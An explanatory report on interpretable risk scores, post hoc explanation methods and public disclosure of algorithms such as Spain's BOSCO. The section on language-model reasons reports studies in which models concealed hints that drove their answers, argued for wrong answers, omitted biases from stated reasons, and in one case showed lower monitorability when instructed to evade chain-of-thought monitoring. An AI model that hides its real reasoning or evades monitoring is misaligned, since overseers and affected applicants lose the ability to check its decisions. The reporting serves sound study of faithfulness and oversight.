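*R*(*ε*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

*F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* measures a model's error, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, and *ε* is the margin. If the best model is wrong for 30 per cent of people and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for 31 per cent or fewer.

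When an outcome depends heavily on chance, or on things no database records, no model can predict it very well, and many predict it about equally well. The more numerous and varied these models are, the more likely one of them is simple. Suppose one accurate model in a million is simple. A set of 100 accurate models would almost certainly contain no simple one, but a set of ten million would almost certainly contain several. This calculation assumes that simple models turn up in the set at random, which nobody can guarantee. Rudin offers the argument as a theory and only suspects that large sets of about equally accurate models, called Rashomon sets, are common. The argument still gives an agency a reason to look for a readable model before buying a complex one.

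Models in a large Rashomon set can also disagree about many people, even though they are about equally accurate. Two models that are each wrong about 300 people in 1,000 could disagree about as many as 600 of them. The invented shoplifter had a high PSA score for a new arrest, while the rule list predicted no arrest. Those models predict arrest over different periods, but two models built for the same purpose can also disagree. When they do, an agency can't use accuracy alone to choose between them, and its choice determines who gets flagged.

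### Testing the accuracy claim

Researchers usually compare risk scores by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a score that predicts missed hearings, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on any cut-off, but it measures only how well the score ranks people, so doubling everyone's estimated risk would not change it.

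Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial decision tools, including the public PSA and the secret COMPAS. Some recent PSA results fall below that range.

| | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues, two New Mexico districts | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |
| Lovins and Magnuson, Multnomah County | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.524 |

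Among people facing felony charges in Multnomah County, the AUC was only 0.587 for missing court and 0.592 for a new arrest. The violence flag was barely better than guessing, and the county does not show it to judges. Researchers describe such values differently. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.607, the AUC for missing court among Black defendants, "acceptable", while anything from 0.56 to 0.63 is poor under the benchmark that Severson and colleagues use.

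COMPAS is the best-known test of whether a secret model is accurate enough to justify its secrecy. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with a simple formula that used only age and the number of past convictions. On about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time and the formula about 67 per cent. Rudin reports that the CORELS rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS in the same county.

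These comparisons show that courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy or its long questionnaire. They are weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS does not seem to be one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that attempts to reconstruct it suggest a roughly linear formula. They describe the evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed. This may be because courts usually give these tools only a handful of facts, such as age, record and pending charges, which leaves few intricate patterns for a complex model to find. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, a system used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

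Rudin's claim looks less secure for tables of data in general than it did in 2019. Boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees that each correct the mistakes of those before, have long been hard to beat. Tabular foundation models are newer neural networks that train on huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new table without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that its model clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabArena*, a larger comparison from the same year, also found such models excellent on smaller tables. Boosted trees were still strong contenders in that comparison, and both kinds of model are far too complex for a person to read.

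A welfare office can't predict how models would perform on its own claims from an average over dozens of tables. It can find out by fitting a readable model and a complex one to the same past cases, then testing both on cases not used for fitting. Even a small gap in accuracy can matter, because one percentage point over 100,000 decisions means 1,000 more mistakes. Letting claimants check the calculation may or may not justify those extra mistakes.

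A model can also perform differently in an office than in a test. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, 91 per cent of forms with nine entries will have no errors, compared with about 25 per cent of the much longer COMPAS surveys. Multnomah County chose the PSA partly because it needs no interview, so staff can fill it in from court records for everyone booked into the jail. A complex model would have to be noticeably better on clean data to make up for needing a longer form.

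### Images and free text

Most of the evidence for readable models comes from data in tables. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, so a model that assigned points to a few of them would be useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning makes its largest gains on audio, video and text.

Rudin and her colleagues have tried a different way to make image models readable. Their network learns typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It compares a new picture with these parts and adds up the similarities to reach an answer, and the user can see which parts matched. Rudin says these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, though they are harder to train. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, so a user who sees two matching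 patches has to guess whether the match depends on colour, shape or lighting. Good results in identifying sparrows also may not carry over to a task as different as diagnosing cancer.

Free text poses a similar problem for welfare offices and employers. An agency could have a language model pick out a few facts from a letter, such as whether the claimant mentions a hospital stay, and put those facts into a readable score. A caseworker could check each fact against the letter without understanding the language model. However, the score would ignore anything the developers had not thought to ask about, which might include the claimant's best argument.

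### What a clear model can hide

Seeing a model's calculation can make people worse at noticing when the result is wrong, although Rudin expects readers of a clear model to notice what it leaves out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate the prices of New York flats. Some could see the model's factors and weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Participants who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also less able to correct its large mistakes on unusual flats, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload.

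Pricing a flat online is much less serious than deciding bail, and judges have more time to learn one model. Even so, an agency cannot assume that a readable model will lead its reviewers to catch a larger share of errors. Pointing out what is odd about a case before reviewers see the calculation may help.

Readers may also miss a fault because it is in the records behind the calculation. The PSA predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. It also counts a missed hearing against someone even if the court later dismissed the case. Severson and colleagues point out that prosecutors influence the outcomes too, through the charges they file and how long a case stays open. In a district that takes twice as long to finish its cases, defendants have more time to be arrested again and more hearings to miss.

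The charge police choose can affect a score. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) examine how the PSA responds to booking charges that do not end in a conviction in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. Suppose the invented shoplifter pushed a guard on his way out and police book him for robbery, which the court's list classes as violent. The new violent arrest adds two points, which brings him to four and triggers the violence flag. If the prosecutor later reduces the charge to theft, staff should recalculate the score and the flag will disappear, but the judge may already have set bail.

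Reading a model can sometimes expose problems in its data. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues found that their additive model for pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a lower risk of death. This was because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home the people who most needed care. The doctors caught the fault because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. A judge who reads that the PSA adds two points for being under 23 has no similar warning that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note.

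## Explanations attached to opaque models

Despite Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations, a lender or hospital that keeps a model too complex to read still has to give its staff and the public some explanation. Three well-known methods alter the facts of a case, run the altered versions through the model and record how the output changes. They do not need access to the model's weights, so they work on both neural networks and simple sums.

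### Imitating the model near one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the fact that a short formula can match a complicated model over a small range of cases, even if none matches it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tested it on text and images.

To explain a refused loan, the program makes thousands of altered copies of the application, some with a different income and some without a missed payment, and runs each through the model. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application, then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs. In symbols, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

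Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the complex model's output for copy *z*, *π*(*z*) weights the copy by its resemblance to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for using many factors. The result might be that a missed payment adds 12 percentage points to the predicted risk and eight years at the same address subtracts 5.

A reviewer can check each listed fact against the file. The applicant learns which facts counted, but not how much any of them would have to change to alter the decision. Developers can read many such lists and look for factors that should not affect the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which patients' identification numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model trained on those records would look accurate in testing and then fail on new patients, but an explanation that listed the identification number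 would expose the fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models they could read, which used at most ten words to classify each product review. LIME's lists included more than 90 per cent of the words these models used. LIME can be much less accurate when a model's output changes irregularly even among very similar cases, but it can measure and report how poorly its sum fits the model.

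### Dividing the score among the facts

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model explanation, the players are the facts about a person, and the winnings are the gap between that person's score and the average score.

For example, a lender's model might estimate the risk of default from two facts. The applicants are spread evenly across the four groups in the table, so the average risk is 30 per cent. The lender refuses anyone above 35 per cent.

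| | Missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60% | 20% |
| High income | 30% | 10% |

An applicant with a low income and a missed payment scores 60 per cent, 30 points above average. If the low income is considered first, it raises the expected risk from 30 to 40 per cent, the average of 60 and 20, and the missed payment then adds 20 points. In the opposite order, the missed payment raises the expected risk from 30 to 45 per cent, and the low income adds the other 15 points. Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for income and 17.5 for the missed payment.

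With *n* facts, the value for fact *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other facts. Here |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only those facts are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*. A model with 20 facts has about a million sets, so software often estimates the sum from a sample.

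The contributions add up to the whole gap, so a reviewer can see how much of a high score depends on one doubtful entry. A developer can average the sizes of the contributions over thousands of people to see which facts affect scores most. But applicants can easily misread the contributions. The refused applicant might think that a high income would lower the risk by 12.5 points to 47.5 per cent, which would still mean refusal. In fact, the model would put the risk at 30 per cent, and the lender would accept.

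### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to a different decision, for example "With £200 more in monthly income, you would have been accepted." A decision may have several such explanations. In the two-fact example, either a high income or a clean payment record would have been enough.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations after every automated decision, favourable or not, to help them understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change before applying again. The paper reads the GDPR as giving no binding right to an explanation, a question the Court of Justice later addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

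To find a counterfactual, the program searches for an altered case *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired result *y′*, and the second measures how far the altered case is from the real one, *x*. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. To compare changes in different units, such as pounds of income and years at an address, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies between people, then adding the results.

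Their own test shows that the explanation depends on how changes in different inputs are weighted. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. It predicted below-average marks for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The explanation program then looked for changes that would raise the prediction. When one grade point counted the same as one exam point, it proposed a grade average of 5.3, above the usual American maximum of 4. When each change was scaled by how much that measure typically varies, it left the grades alone and proposed an exam score of 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

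Some counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual without any mention of race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

A reviewer who learns that another £200 of income would reverse a refusal knows to check the payslips first. The advice is less certain for the applicant because it assumes everything else stays the same. A better-paid job might add the £200 but reset the number of years with the current employer, and the lender might replace its model before the applicant tries again.

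### Conflicting explanations of one decision

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Some conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions, and others come from settings that the applicant never sees.

Shapley values depend on the comparison group. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with its existing customers, all of whom have high incomes and half of whom have missed a payment. The average risk is now 20 per cent. Income adds 25 points for the applicant, and the missed payment adds 15. The order of importance has reversed, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

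LIME's explanation depends on how far the altered copies may differ from the real case. Suppose a model gives a risk of 30 per cent to anyone earning under £1,800 a month and 10 per cent to everyone else, and an applicant earns £1,700. If the copies have incomes between £1,650 and £1,750, they all get 30 per cent and income seems irrelevant. If the copies are spread evenly from £1,400 to £2,000 and count equally, each extra £100 seems to reduce the risk by about 4.4 percentage points. A counterfactual would show that earning £100 more brings the risk down to 10 per cent. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this makes its explanations uncertain.

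According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), practitioners have little evidence for choosing between explanation methods that disagree. The paper proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This would spare staff some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. A model's owner can even make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. An agency should at least choose the method and its settings before it sees any results, and use the same ones for everyone.

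### Explanations beside biased advice

Regulators have suggested that explanations could help staff notice a model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

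Each clinician then saw three cases with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw images that explained the advice by marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73.0 per cent baseline.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
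| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered 2.3 of those points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even the upper end of the interval is well short of the full loss. The images showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians may have seen a marked area without working out what in it had affected the prediction.

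Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding an image explanation brought it to 88.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates the study as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so their study cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

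An agency can test whether its reviewers use the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the links between factors and their contributions, then gave clinicians the faulty explanations without telling them. If an agency's reviewers decide the same way with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations is not helping them.

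### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write their own explanations. Developers train reasoning models to produce intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced that answer. The model generates it word by word, like any other text, so it is not necessarily a record of the calculation.

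In April 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a test of faithfulness in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line attributing one of the answers to a Stanford professor. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Chains of thought from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and those from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. The unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of accuracy.

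In another part of the study, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. Anthropic cautions that the tests were contrived, and that models might be unable to leave out their real reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less of it in reasoning models.

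In a newer study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran similar tests on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and found that they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. When the user suggested an answer, the average was 53.9 per cent. A caseworker who adds "I think we should refuse this one" to a file gives a model a similar hint.

Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. Keywords alone cannot establish that, but the gap matters because an applicant would normally receive only the final answer.

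The scoring method accounts for some of the variation. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers and got faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. For one model, two of the methods gave rates 30.6 percentage points apart. Young's higher figures therefore do not show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's tests.

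More capable models do not necessarily produce more revealing reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to detect unwanted behaviour. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show how often the model would leave out a reason in ordinary office work.

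### What a refusal letter can establish

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated influences on a language model's decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They created pairs of applications that differed in one respect and gave both versions to the model. An influence counted as unstated if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction but the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different outcomes.

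One test used pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable when it refused one application and said good credit outweighed it when it approved the other.

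All seven models in the study were influenced by factors missing from their explanations. In the hiring task, five favoured women without citing gender. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to write the altered applications, and although they filtered out poor ones, some pairs may have differed in more ways than intended.

A letter that gives debt as the reason for refusing a loan can be true, and debt may be sufficient grounds under the lender's rules, even if something else decided the outcome. An appeal body can check whether the debt figure is right and whether the rules allow a refusal on that ground, but it cannot tell from the letter whether the same applicant with a different religion would have got the loan. A person's written reasons have the same weakness, but an agency can run a model again on an altered file, which it cannot do with an employee who remembers the first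 version.

Stated reasons still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that one model predicted another's decision in a related case more accurately when it could read the other's explanation. This was true for every model evaluated. However, an explanation that improves predictions for most applicants can still omit something that matters to a few.

Agencies should be especially careful with advice about what to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked language models what change to a case would have altered their decision, then tested each proposed change in a new session. The models were unreliable, often proposing changes that were larger than necessary or too small to alter the decision. Before sending a letter that says £200 more would have been enough, a lender should rerun the application with the extra £200 and everything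 else unchanged.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Defenders of post hoc explanations argue that even incomplete ones can help find faults and support appeals. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats post hoc explanations as one signal to use alongside other ways of testing a model.

The case for using explanations to debug models is fairly good. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94 per cent of the time on messages from the same collection but only 57.3 per cent on new web pages. Explanations from LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Online workers without expertise in machine learning then used the explanations to choose words to remove. After three rounds of a few minutes each, they produced models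 that did much better on the new pages.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. It is also easier to see that a model is wrong to rely on snow than to see that it is wrong to rely on a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

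These students were judging the model, while the clinicians in the JAMA experiment were judging a patient. That may be part of the reason explanations seemed to help the students but not the clinicians. Developers can compare explanations across many cases and have time to investigate an odd one. A reviewer with a full caseload sees one explanation at a time and has to decide the case. The evidence therefore does not support relying on explanations to protect people from a biased model.

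Of these explanations, counterfactuals are the best suited to appeals. Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply to a counterfactual that the agency has tested on the model itself, because the changed input does produce the other result. If a refused applicant learns that £200 more income would have been enough and finds that the lender left out £250 of regular overtime, they can appeal to have that error corrected. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs different evidence. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is the best way to uncover systematic bias, and that requires the results of many people's applications.

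## Publishing the algorithm

An explanation usually covers one decision and comes from the organisation that made it. Publishing the algorithm gives outsiders something they can check for themselves. "Open" can describe a system that an agency merely admits to using or one that anybody can download and run. How much an agency should disclose depends on the purpose of the disclosure.

### Why publish, and how much

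To find errors, people have to compare what the software does with what it should do. For a benefit with fixed conditions, they need the law and either the code or a way to run test cases. No law defines the correct risk score for a person, so checking risk scores also requires records of what later happened to the people scored.

Someone contesting a refusal needs to know which facts the software used in their case, and which condition they failed or which entries raised their score. Source code doesn't contain this information, because the code is the same for every applicant.

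A third argument for publication is that software that decides who gets a benefit works much like a law, so it should be under democratic control. A programmer who misreads the statute in effect amends it without a vote. Democratic control requires publishing all the rules, including weights and cut-offs, in a form that legislators can read, preferably before anyone applies them. Some Spanish scholars have argued that such code is legally a regulation, which would make publication automatic. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, reads a recent Supreme Court judgment as rejecting that view. The court treated software as something the state can own, so judges must weigh access against other interests.

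Officials may also design a system more carefully if they expect outsiders to inspect it, and even a modest disclosure might be enough to have this effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which public registers of algorithms pushed organisations to take stock of their systems and identify the risks. That would be useful even if few citizens read the registers.

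### What outsiders can check

| What the agency discloses | What an outsider can check | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system exists | Whether there is something to ask about | How it works |
| Register entry | Stated purpose, data sources and legal basis | Whether the entry is accurate |
| Documentation and test results | Whether the design fits the law | Whether the code follows the design |
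| Source code | Hand-written rules, line by line | Anything the model learned from data |
| Code and trained weights | The output for any invented case | How often it is wrong about real people |
| Data, or a way to run tests on it | Error rates, overall and by group | Mistakes in the records themselves |

An agency does not have to go through these levels in order. It could keep its code private and still let anyone type in an invented household and see the result.

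Code contains the whole calculation when software follows hand-written rules, but only part of it when the software uses a trained model. In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chose posts for people's feeds, but not the trained weights or the training data. Readers could see which reactions the system tried to predict, such as likes and replies, and how it combined the predictions into a ranking. Without the weights, they could not compute the predictions or reproduce anyone's feed. Even with the weights, they would have needed each user's history, which X could not reasonably publish.

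Publishing the wrong part of a system can leave the most important choices hidden. Parcoursup, France's national platform for university admissions, matches applicants to places using rankings that the universities supply. The government published the platform's code in 2018, but universities did not have to publish the criteria or the spreadsheets that many of them used to produce the rankings. Suppose a course has 300 places and an applicant is ranked 340th. Leaving aside the quotas, anyone can confirm from the national code that she gets an offer once 40 people above her have dropped out. She cannot find out from the code why she was ranked 340th, or whether the university counted her mathematics marks twice.

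A students' union took the matter to court. In April 2020 France's Constitutional Council let the universities keep their deliberations confidential, but required each one to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say to what extent it had used an algorithm. Applicants can use that information to question a result, though it comes too late to help them decide where to apply.

### Spain's energy discount

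Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. The rules became stricter after a court ruling in 2016, and existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. Government software called BOSCO checked the applications. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, published by the free-software charity FSFE, puts the number approved at close to 1.5 million, compared with 2.4 million recipients under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million people who met the criteria. These figures do not measure BOSCO's mistakes, because the rules had changed and some eligible people may never have applied.

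The applicant's electricity company enters the details, and BOSCO returns one of three answers: the person qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. It gives a reason only when the person could not be checked. The company then grants or refuses the discount, and no official looks at the refusals.

Rejected applicants began contacting Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid that had built its own calculator for the discount from the published rules. Comparing the calculator with BOSCO suggested that BOSCO was turning away people who qualified. FSFE describes a widow who applied on grounds of low income. As a pensioner she was entitled to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also found that BOSCO required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention.

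In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code, and got no reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. In 2021 and 2024 courts upheld the refusal to release the code and added security as a ground. A ministry official had warned that attackers could search the code for a "zero-day" flaw, one unknown to the software's makers, and might then reach databases showing who was disabled or a victim of domestic violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) also reports a warning that attackers might use the system to mine cryptocurrency.

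Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned these decisions on 11 September 2025. The judges reasoned in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) that intellectual property exists mainly to let creators recover their costs and to encourage further work. That purpose matters little when the state has written a program to perform a public duty and does not compete in a market. (Companies that sell software to governments have a stronger claim.) The ministry could also limit any harm by forbidding Civio to circulate the code or by imposing a duty of confidentiality. The judgment therefore gives Civio a right of access but does not guarantee one to the public.

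The court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure makes security vulnerabilities more severe. But the government's cryptology centre had said this was true of any computer program. The judges held that if such a general risk were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain source code, and that the law requires competing interests to be weighed in each case. They noted that BOSCO's code contains no personal data and that Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app. They also said outside scrutiny could make the program safer, but conceded that this benefit was as hypothetical as the risk.

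Several features of BOSCO counted in favour of access to its code. It decided automatically, it gave refused applicants no reasons, and a single fault would affect thousands of cases. Spain also had no independent authority supervising such programs. The ministry had offered a description of how BOSCO worked, but the Tribunal Supremo found this insufficient because no one could check whether the instructions matched the law without seeing the code.

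At the end of 2025 Civio still did not have the code, and it planned to spend part of 2026 enforcing the judgment. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a project announced that August in which Civio will make new requests to other agencies and record which ones resist the ruling. The paper does not report that BOSCO's code was delivered or that anyone learned anything from it. The public learned about faults in BOSCO from refused applicants, Civio's comparison and the documents the ministry did release.

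### Did anyone need the code?

Tahirí Moreno welcomes the judgment but thinks it rests on a factual mistake. BOSCO applies fixed conditions with no room for discretion, so applicants can prove an error by showing that they meet the conditions. An official who compared the refusals with the applications would soon have noticed the fault. In Moreno's view, the serious failures were that the refusals came without reasons and that no human checked them, and access to the code does not make up for either failure.

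This is convincing for the widow, once she knows about the rule that entitles her, but less so for faults that nobody has complained about. If eligibility depended on ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 combinations, and some might apply to only a few hundred families in the country. With a working copy of the program, Civio could test all 1,024 and compare each result with the law. A public test page would work nearly as well, so this is a better argument for some way of testing BOSCO than for publishing its source code in particular.

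The code matters more in a second Spanish case, which concerns the program that Madrid's regional government uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants. A fair draw and a rigged one can produce the same panel, so no individual result would expose a fault. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal in the case the day before the BOSCO judgment. The transparency council, which had changed its mind about source code since 2019, brought the appeal.

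Civio says the BOSCO ruling now covers every public algorithm that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno reads it more narrowly, because it directly affects only one program and the court said only that transparency may sometimes require source code. Other agencies will probably argue that their systems are different.

### Registers

Most public disclosure is far less detailed than code. A register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses, with a short description of each. The Netherlands has a national register, and many Dutch cities keep their own. De Troya and colleagues studied the register of an unnamed city, which listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They chose to examine the entry for Avola, a program that applies the welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible.

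The entry listed Avola's data sources and the legal articles it applies, explained how to complain, and stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers asked eight people to assess it, four from the city and four from ombudsman's offices and campaign groups. Six of them then added what was missing to a map of the system. Campaigners could not tell how Avola worked in practice, or under what conditions caseworkers disagreed with it. The entry recorded that the city had done the two risk assessments, but not what they found, who was consulted or which version of the software they covered.

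City staff let the researchers read one of these assessments. It answered a question about how the city measured errors by describing them as "so marginal that no number can be attached". An outsider who read only the register would have seen a "yes" beside this assessment and might have assumed that someone had measured the error rate. One participant in the study, a researcher for an ombudsman, said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, and a study of eight people discussing one entry cannot show what Dutch registers are like in general. But Rotterdam's court of auditors had already concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

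Britain has had trouble getting public bodies to publish entries at all. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool, its purpose, its data and the part that staff play in decisions. DWP's record of its advances model follows this template. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The share of tools in use that those records covered is hard to estimate, because outsiders may not know about a tool that a department leaves out.

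A journalist or a lawyer can at least use a register to work out what to ask for next. A link to the full risk assessment and a dated error rate would help them more than another paragraph of general description.

### Gaming, security and privacy

Agencies often object that people who know the rules will game them. This objection is weak for BOSCO, whose conditions are already in the law, but more serious for scores that rely on indirect signs. If the lender published its secret rule, which counts missed payments and a recent change of address, some applicants may start paying bills on time, which the lender should welcome. Others may hide a move, which would make the score less accurate. Applicants can't change their age, so publishing its weight would help them game the score only if they could lie about their age undetected.

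Keeping the algorithm secret also protects less against fraud than it seems to. An organised fraudster can send in dozens of applications and learn from the results, whereas an honest claimant usually applies once.

Random checks of unflagged cases can also measure gaming. In the invented example of 100 requests for an advance, three of the 75 unflagged requests were fraudulent, or 4 per cent. If two of the seven fraudsters the software flagged learned to stay below the cut-off, there would be five frauds among 77 unflagged requests, or 6.5 per cent. With 10,000 requests, random checks on a tenth of the unflagged ones would find about 30 frauds before publication and 50 after. An agency that saw such a rise could withhold the exact cut-off or change the factors that people had learned to manipulate. Cnaf's release of its code gives France a chance to collect such figures, without which the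 gaming objection is a guess.

The security objection should be assessed as it was in the BOSCO case, where the judges asked what that particular program could expose. Published code should not contain passwords or network addresses. If a flaw in the program could open the tax database, the ministry has to fix it whether or not Civio reads the code. Tahirí Moreno points out that attackers have broken into several Spanish public systems in recent years, and secrecy did not close those security gaps.

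Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding material. Rules contain no personal data, but case records do, and a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from. Deleting names is often not enough, because a few facts such as a birth date, a postcode and the number of children may identify a family.

OPAL, short for Open Algorithms, sends the code to the data instead of releasing the data. Researchers at MIT and Imperial College London developed it with the phone company Orange and other partners, and tried it on phone records in Senegal and Colombia. A researcher writes a program to answer a question, and reviewers check that it is safe and has a legitimate purpose. The data holder then runs it on its own servers and returns only totals or averages. The "open" algorithm is the researcher's program, which others can inspect. A welfare office could use the same arrangement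 to let outsiders compare refusal rates between groups without giving them any files.

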